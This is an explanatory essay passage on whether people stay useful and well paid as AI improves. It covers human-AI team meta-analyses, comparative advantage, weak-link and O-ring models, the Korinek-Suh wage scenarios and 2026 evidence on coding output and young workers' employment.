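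The average shortfall may be somewhat exaggerated. The comparison uses the higher of the two solo scores in each experiment, and when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone, where cooperation might help most. Most of the AI in these experiments was not the generative kind that writes text or makes images.

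Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using a system of AI agents that finds new papers and extracts their results. As of 26 October 2026, the new analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. The first batch of candidate papers included trials from clinical medicine, software engineering and education.

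| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons that included the AI alone | 370 | 171 |

Better AI had not produced complementarity on average. The shortfall looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, and leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the new estimate to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. The rest could show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

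Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This makes sense, because a person who does her own part has fewer chances to spoil the AI's by overriding it. But the evidence is weak. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

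The automated method may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90 percent of the first one's decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers. It also found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. The pair has less room to improve on a stronger AI, unless people have also learned when not to interfere.

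### After the AI passes the person

A person can remain useful for some time after an AI becomes better than she is. In the worked example, the AI overtakes her when its accuracy passes 80 percent, but she keeps improving the result until the AI's accuracy reaches 97.6 percent. By then its error rate has fallen about eightfold, from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. If its error rate halved every year, that would take about three years.

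That assumes the AI's errors stay equally easy to notice, but the obvious ones will probably disappear first as it improves. If she caught only a tenth of its errors instead of half, she would stop helping once its accuracy reached 89 percent, after less than a year. She could stay useful for longer by learning to override it less often.

In chess, a person and an engine together could beat an engine alone for much longer. Edwards won a game in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, with a new move that he describes as "human inspired and computer confirmed". Freestyle and correspondence players had strong incentives, plenty of practice with engines and, in correspondence play, weeks to think. Participants in a short experiment have few of these advantages. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online task marketplaces also tended to benefit less from AI than others. The average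 loss in experiments where the AI was stronger may therefore underestimate what experienced users can add.

People may still be able to choose which problems an AI works on when they can no longer improve its answers. Edwards did something like this in correspondence chess. He recommends that White choose openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. By choosing the opening, he chose the kind of problem the two computers would have to solve. This gave him a role after engines had surpassed him at finding moves, but it brought him no ordinary wins in the 32nd final.

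People may stay useful for longer at choosing the problem in work where, unlike in chess, no rules fix what counts as success. An AI could design a better house than any architect and still need to find out whether the family would rather have a larger kitchen or a larger garden. The family may know little about building, but the right answer depends on what they want. Telling the AI need not take them long, however. Choosing a promising research question is a different skill, and an AI could eventually surpass people at it.

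Checking the AI's results may be less secure work, because checkers, like anyone who overrides the AI, help only if they fix more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an editor corrects a model's legal summaries. If the model improves but she keeps changing the same share of its correct sentences, she will eventually introduce more mistakes than she removes. She would then do better to check only the kinds of passage where she knows the model is weak, or to stop checking.

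A person checking an AI's work is more likely to help by bringing new information than by rereading the same page and forming a second opinion. They can repeat a measurement, examine the patient or phone a witness. When GPT-4.1 redid the medical literature reviews, for example, a person could have improved the results by emailing the studies' authors for unpublished data, without changing anything the model had got right. People could lose this advantage once the model can send email itself.

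## Whether people keep economic value when AI is better at most tasks

A person who can no longer improve an AI's answers may still be worth hiring, because employers care about cost as well as quality. Her pay depends on how scarce AI is, whether there is necessary work it can't do, and whether customers want a person to do the work.

### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

A producer has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less other output than anyone else to do it. Someone can be worse than everyone else at every job and still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

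Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 20 circuits or treat 10 patients, while a person can design 1 circuit or treat 2 patients. The machine is better at both. But every patient it treats costs 2 circuits that it could have designed, whereas a person gives up only half a circuit. With one machine and ten people, an hour's work produces:

| | Circuits | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| The machine and the people all divide the hour equally between both jobs | 15 | 15 |
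| The machine designs circuits and the people treat patients | 20 | 20 |

Both totals rise by a third, although nobody has become more skilled. If treating a patient earns one circuit, a person earns 2 circuits an hour, twice as many as she could design herself. The machine's owner also gains, because he gives up one circuit per treatment instead of two.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI someday becomes better than them at every task. In his example, an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's $200, but the same compute could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using the compute for medicine would give up $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job. Smith argues that compute will always be limited, so it will always be worth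 more in other uses than in some of the jobs people can do.

This explains why people might keep working, but not what they would earn. In the circuit example, suppose owners add machines until it is worth using some of them to treat patients too. A treatment then costs 2 circuits, because that is what a machine gives up to provide it. A person now earns 4 circuits an hour, double what she earned before, but she can't earn any more than that. She treats a fifth as many patients as a machine does, so nobody will pay more for an hour of her time than for a fifth of an hour of machine time. As machine time gets cheaper, her maximum wage falls with it:

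| Price of an hour of machine time | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |

Whether this makes her poorer depends on what she buys. If machines make all of it and prices fall as fast as her wage, she can still afford 4 circuits for each hour she works. But food and housing also need land and energy, and if those stay expensive, $1 an hour may not be enough to live on.

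Smith's reply to people who expect compute to become extremely cheap is too strong. He argues that a richer society will demand more AI, so the value of AI's best uses will keep rising and it will never make sense to use AI for its least productive ones. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work if they have enough compute. In this model, for a given state of technology, the real value of an extra unit of compute never rises as the supply grows, because the economy has already put compute to its best uses. New inventions can raise that value, but only if they arrive faster than companies add chips.

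Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage does not always lead both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and sets their relative price. The machines do this in the circuit example once there are enough of them.

The time spent handing work between people and AI can also outweigh a person's comparative advantage. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can let AI carry out several consecutive steps without a person in between. They find that the firm may then give AI a step in which a person has a comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer might have a comparative advantage in checking one clause of a contract, but if she needs ten minutes to read the rest first, the firm may prefer to let AI do the whole job.

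### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply once motor vehicles became available. Smith thinks this happened because horses needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and the land and workers had more profitable uses. Smith doesn't think horses became too expensive to feed, since calories were getting cheaper.

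People and AI compete for energy. Smith accepts that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He considers this unlikely, partly because governments would step in and partly because energy isn't the main limit on compute. He cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Unlike a shortage of energy, a shortage of chip factories protects human workers, because it limits AI without taking away something people need to live.

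Several replies to Smith concern pay and the number of jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs pay enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold when AI is this capable.

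These critics are right about what comparative advantage proves, and Smith has since made clear that he was describing a possibility. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that people keep good jobs if something limits AI without limiting people, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Unlike horses, people can demand such laws, but the hopeful case then depends on politics as much as on trade.

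Smith also worries about how quickly comparative advantage could shift. AI might take over medicine, but the work could return to people ten years later, when the compute had become more valuable elsewhere and medical schools had already declined.

### Work that holds everything else back

The discussion so far has assumed that AI could do every job. If it can't do some essential ones, people may earn much more. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to improve can limit growth, however good the economy gets at everything else. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth therefore accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

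The formula that described labour and compute in AI research also shows who gains. Suppose AI can do half of all work, people must do the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between the halves is 0.5. AI then produces ten times as much of its half:

| | Work AI can do | Work only people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount produced | 10× | unchanged |
| Share of total income before | 50% | 50% |
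| Share of total income after | 9% | 91% |
| Income for each unit of work | 0.03× | 3.3× |

Total output rises only 1.8-fold, and nearly all the income goes to the half that hasn't improved. Anyone who stays in the automated half and competes with AI earns about 3 percent of their old pay. If everyone there could retrain and move, the average worker would earn 2.8 times as much as before, and total output would rise 3.3-fold. Weak links can therefore make workers much richer as a group, even though those who can't change jobs lose almost all their pay.

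They also spread the benefits of AI over a longer period. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machine productivity has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity in the tasks they study. Over 30 years, a lead of 3 points a year multiplies the productivity of machines relative to people by about 2.4. The main gain from automation comes from moving tasks to whichever is improving faster, and the economy has to do this for one task after another.

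The most direct objection is that AI may remove weak links much sooner than economists expect. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports a much lower projection from Jones and Tonetti's work, with output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. The projections vary so widely because nobody knows how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, and the mathematics of weak links can't determine that speed.

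Wages might not keep rising even if AI takes over people's tasks very slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns new tasks from data, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly. For example, it might be 20 percent after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 5 percent after forty. The economy still grows explosively while wages stagnate in the long run, so people can have work left to do without sharing in the growth.

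### When one bad step spoils the job

Many jobs contain weak links of their own, so getting most of the job right isn't good enough. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study what happens when AI takes over some of the tasks in a job whose output depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks, so when AI takes over one, she can spend more time on the others and do them better.

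Suppose a job has three tasks, and the quality of her work on each equals the share of her day she gives it. At first each has a quality of one third. A machine then becomes able to do any of them at that same quality:

| Tasks the machine does | Quality of her work on each remaining task | Value of the finished job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1× |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.25× |
| 2 | 1 | 3× |
| 3 | none left | 1× |

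If a worker splits her time equally among three tasks and a machine can do each as well as she does, giving the machine two of them triples the value of the job, because she then has three times as much time for the third. Giving it the third task as well would lose the whole gain, so the machine must become three times as good at that task before replacing her is worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating part of a job can raise a worker's pay in this way. Adding up the share of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor way to predict how many workers it will replace.

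The protection can end abruptly, because once the machine is good enough at the last task, the worker has nothing left to concentrate on. Her employer may also need fewer people well before then. If each worker produces three times as much and customers buy no more than before, a third of the staff can do the work. O-ring production can therefore make the remaining workers more valuable while reducing their number.

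### Whether there is always harder work to move to

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank the small tasks that make up human work by how much compute a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all of them. As compute grows, machines can take over harder tasks. Machines eventually do everything if the brain's finite capacity limits how hard human tasks can be, but some work always remains for people if there is no limit.

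New kinds of jobs may not keep people economically valuable. Smith points out that "digital media marketing" wasn't a job in 1950, and that American incomes have risen through decades of automation. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that can do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job exists.

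Wages can fall long before machines do everything. As in the example with the two halves of the economy, the remaining human tasks are weak links. But displaced workers crowd into them, so human labour becomes less scarce. In the model it stays scarce only while:

capital ÷ labour > share of tasks automated ÷ share not automated

Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. When machines do 80 percent of tasks, each automated task gets 12.5 units of machinery and each human task gets 5 units of labour. Labour is still scarce, so it earns more than machinery. When machines do 91 percent, both kinds of task get about 11 units, and a person earns no more than a machine that does the same work. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations with this much machinery, wages rise until machines do just over 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. When the fall ends,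 almost a tenth of all tasks can still be done only by people.

People can avoid this fall if they save and invest in new machines fast enough, since more machinery makes labour scarce again. In the version with no hardest task, Korinek and Suh's formulas and chosen parameters imply these long-run growth rates for wages:

| Share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly wage growth |
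|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | none, after a fall to what machines earn |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a point, because it puts plentiful machinery to better use. Beyond that point, it frees workers faster than investment can create enough machinery for them to work with. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they depend on the assumption that machinery in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year, before subtracting wear and tear, which makes very fast growth possible.

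Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
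| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

A collapse here means that wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work, not to zero. The long-run outcome of the bout of automation is good, but pay is low for nearly a decade first, which is a large part of a working life. An economist who looked only at the end of the simulation would miss that period.

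Scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. Korinek and Suh rerun their business-as-usual scenario with a tenth of income going to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25, although harder tasks always remain. Real economies depend on land and minerals, so endless harder tasks alone would not be enough to sustain wages. Inventions could compensate, since in another version of the model automated research raises the return on labour as well as on capital.

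AI has also advanced faster at tasks that are easy to check and have plentiful data, which a ranking by compute alone leaves out. The last human tasks may be ones that need little thought but that nobody has written down, like the work of the university grants office. That could keep people employed for longer than compute alone suggests, but such work could still run out.

### Work that customers want from a person

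Some work might stay human even if AI could do it perfectly. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), gives the example of sport, which people value for the human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not put sprinters out of work. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose tasks society may choose not to automate. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

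How much such work could pay depends on how people spend as they get richer. Suppose workers now receive two thirds of all income, the economy grows twentyfold, and people end up spending 5 percent of their income on things they want from a person. Workers' total income would then be one and a half times what it is today, although their share of all income would have fallen from two thirds to 5 percent. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending toward healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. Many customers in those areas now expect to deal with a person.

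Restrepo doubts that the preference for human providers is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly. He asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person, or would keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive where the customer wants a result, such as a cure, but less so for sport or friendship, where human involvement is part of what people want.

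Legal responsibility is another source of work, one that depends on rules rather than customers' preferences. A law that requires a doctor's signature on every diagnosis guarantees some work for doctors. But a doctor who only signs might get through hundreds of diagnoses a day, so most doctors could still lose their jobs. Requiring her to examine each patient would preserve far more jobs, but patients would be worse off if the AI was more accurate without her. Governments can also change such laws, and they have a reason to if it would make diagnosis cheaper.

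### Wages that hold while labour's share disappears

In Restrepo's model, people could keep their wages and still become economically marginal. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute will keep growing without limit. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't have to expand, however much people value it.

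Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work or share it with people, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth the compute. If it paid more than the compute that could replace the worker, owners would automate it. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

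output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of human labour)

A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. The compute equivalent is the amount that computers would need to do the same work as all the people. Suppose it is 100 units and A is 1:

| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

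Nobody's wage falls in this example, but wages stop growing with the economy and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

Labour's share could shrink quickly. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If the world's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, computers would match the brains' capacity in less than ten years. Labour's share would then be at most half, and about four years later at most 1 percent. With the higher figure for the brain, both dates would come about four years later. These estimates assume software that uses compute as efficiently as a brain does, which nobody has built for all human work.

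Wages could also keep rising. When Restrepo's model lets AI do scientific research too, better technology raises the output of both people and computers. Suppose compute grows by 20 percent a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that turns this into 10 percent yearly growth in technology. His equations then imply that wages grow by 10 percent a year and output by about 30 percent. Workers would get rich quickly, but their share of income would still fall towards zero. So his conclusion about the share is firmer than the claim that wages stop rising, which comes from the simpler version of his model.

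Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't be worse off than they were before this automation. They could set up a zone without AGI and work there as they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much as they would earn there. He acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. The argument also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose a lot.

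Thompson and colleagues raise a better objection, which is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines, so showing that they would earn more under full automation than people without computers doesn't show that they would earn more than they do now. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that owners of AI could gain enough political power to keep workers' pay below what their work is worth.

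They also doubt that compute will grow as freely as the model assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. They cite a study which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But their evidence that AI would struggle to learn unfamiliar rules is weaker now. It was a top score of 16 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025, and AI made rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 the next year.

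If compute is the main limit during the transition to such an economy, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to the next. If better algorithms are the limit, wages jump. Someone who is the only source of a vital skill can earn a large premium, then suddenly lose it when AI learns the skill.

Restrepo's title refers to a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model of the future, hardly anyone would notice. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) argues that this kind of loss can begin while people still have their jobs, because work means less to someone who knows a machine could do it. Employers may have to pay more to make up for that, but if wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss. A company can profit from demonstrating a machine in public before selling it, because the demonstration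 makes the human alternative less valuable.

### Code, releases and young workers in 2026

No economy has reached the end states in these models, so evidence from 2026 can test only the early stages. That evidence fits the weak-links model fairly well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

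The gap between coding and releases is about what one would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest had not sped up. With an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 times as much coding would then raise releases by 30 percent, and unlimited coding would raise them by only 56 percent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else. But some of the new activity may have been less useful than the old, as with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code.

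Downloads suggest that a weak link lies outside the software company: people have limited time to try new programs. This limits what AI adds to the economy, but it doesn't necessarily create work for programmers. If nobody wants the additional software, an employer may produce the same amount as before with fewer people.

The evidence on jobs is more disputed. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. One explanation is that beginners do the well-defined tasks AI has learned, while experienced workers do more of the judging and coordinating it hasn't. AI would then replace beginners and make experienced workers more productive.

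Causes other than AI could produce a similar gap. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and their jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs can make such a downturn look like an effect of AI unless the study separates the two. Even if AI caused the whole gap, a relative fall of 19 percent would not mean that 19 percent of young workers had lost their jobs, because employers may have hired fewer of them and some may have found other work.

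The gap could still matter more for the future than its size suggests. Experienced people may be the weak link that keeps human work valuable, and they often learned their judgement by doing the routine work that AI now does. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money this year, but in ten years it may have nobody who can tell whether the AI's work is any good. It may not need such people by then, though it has to decide whether to train them long before it knows.
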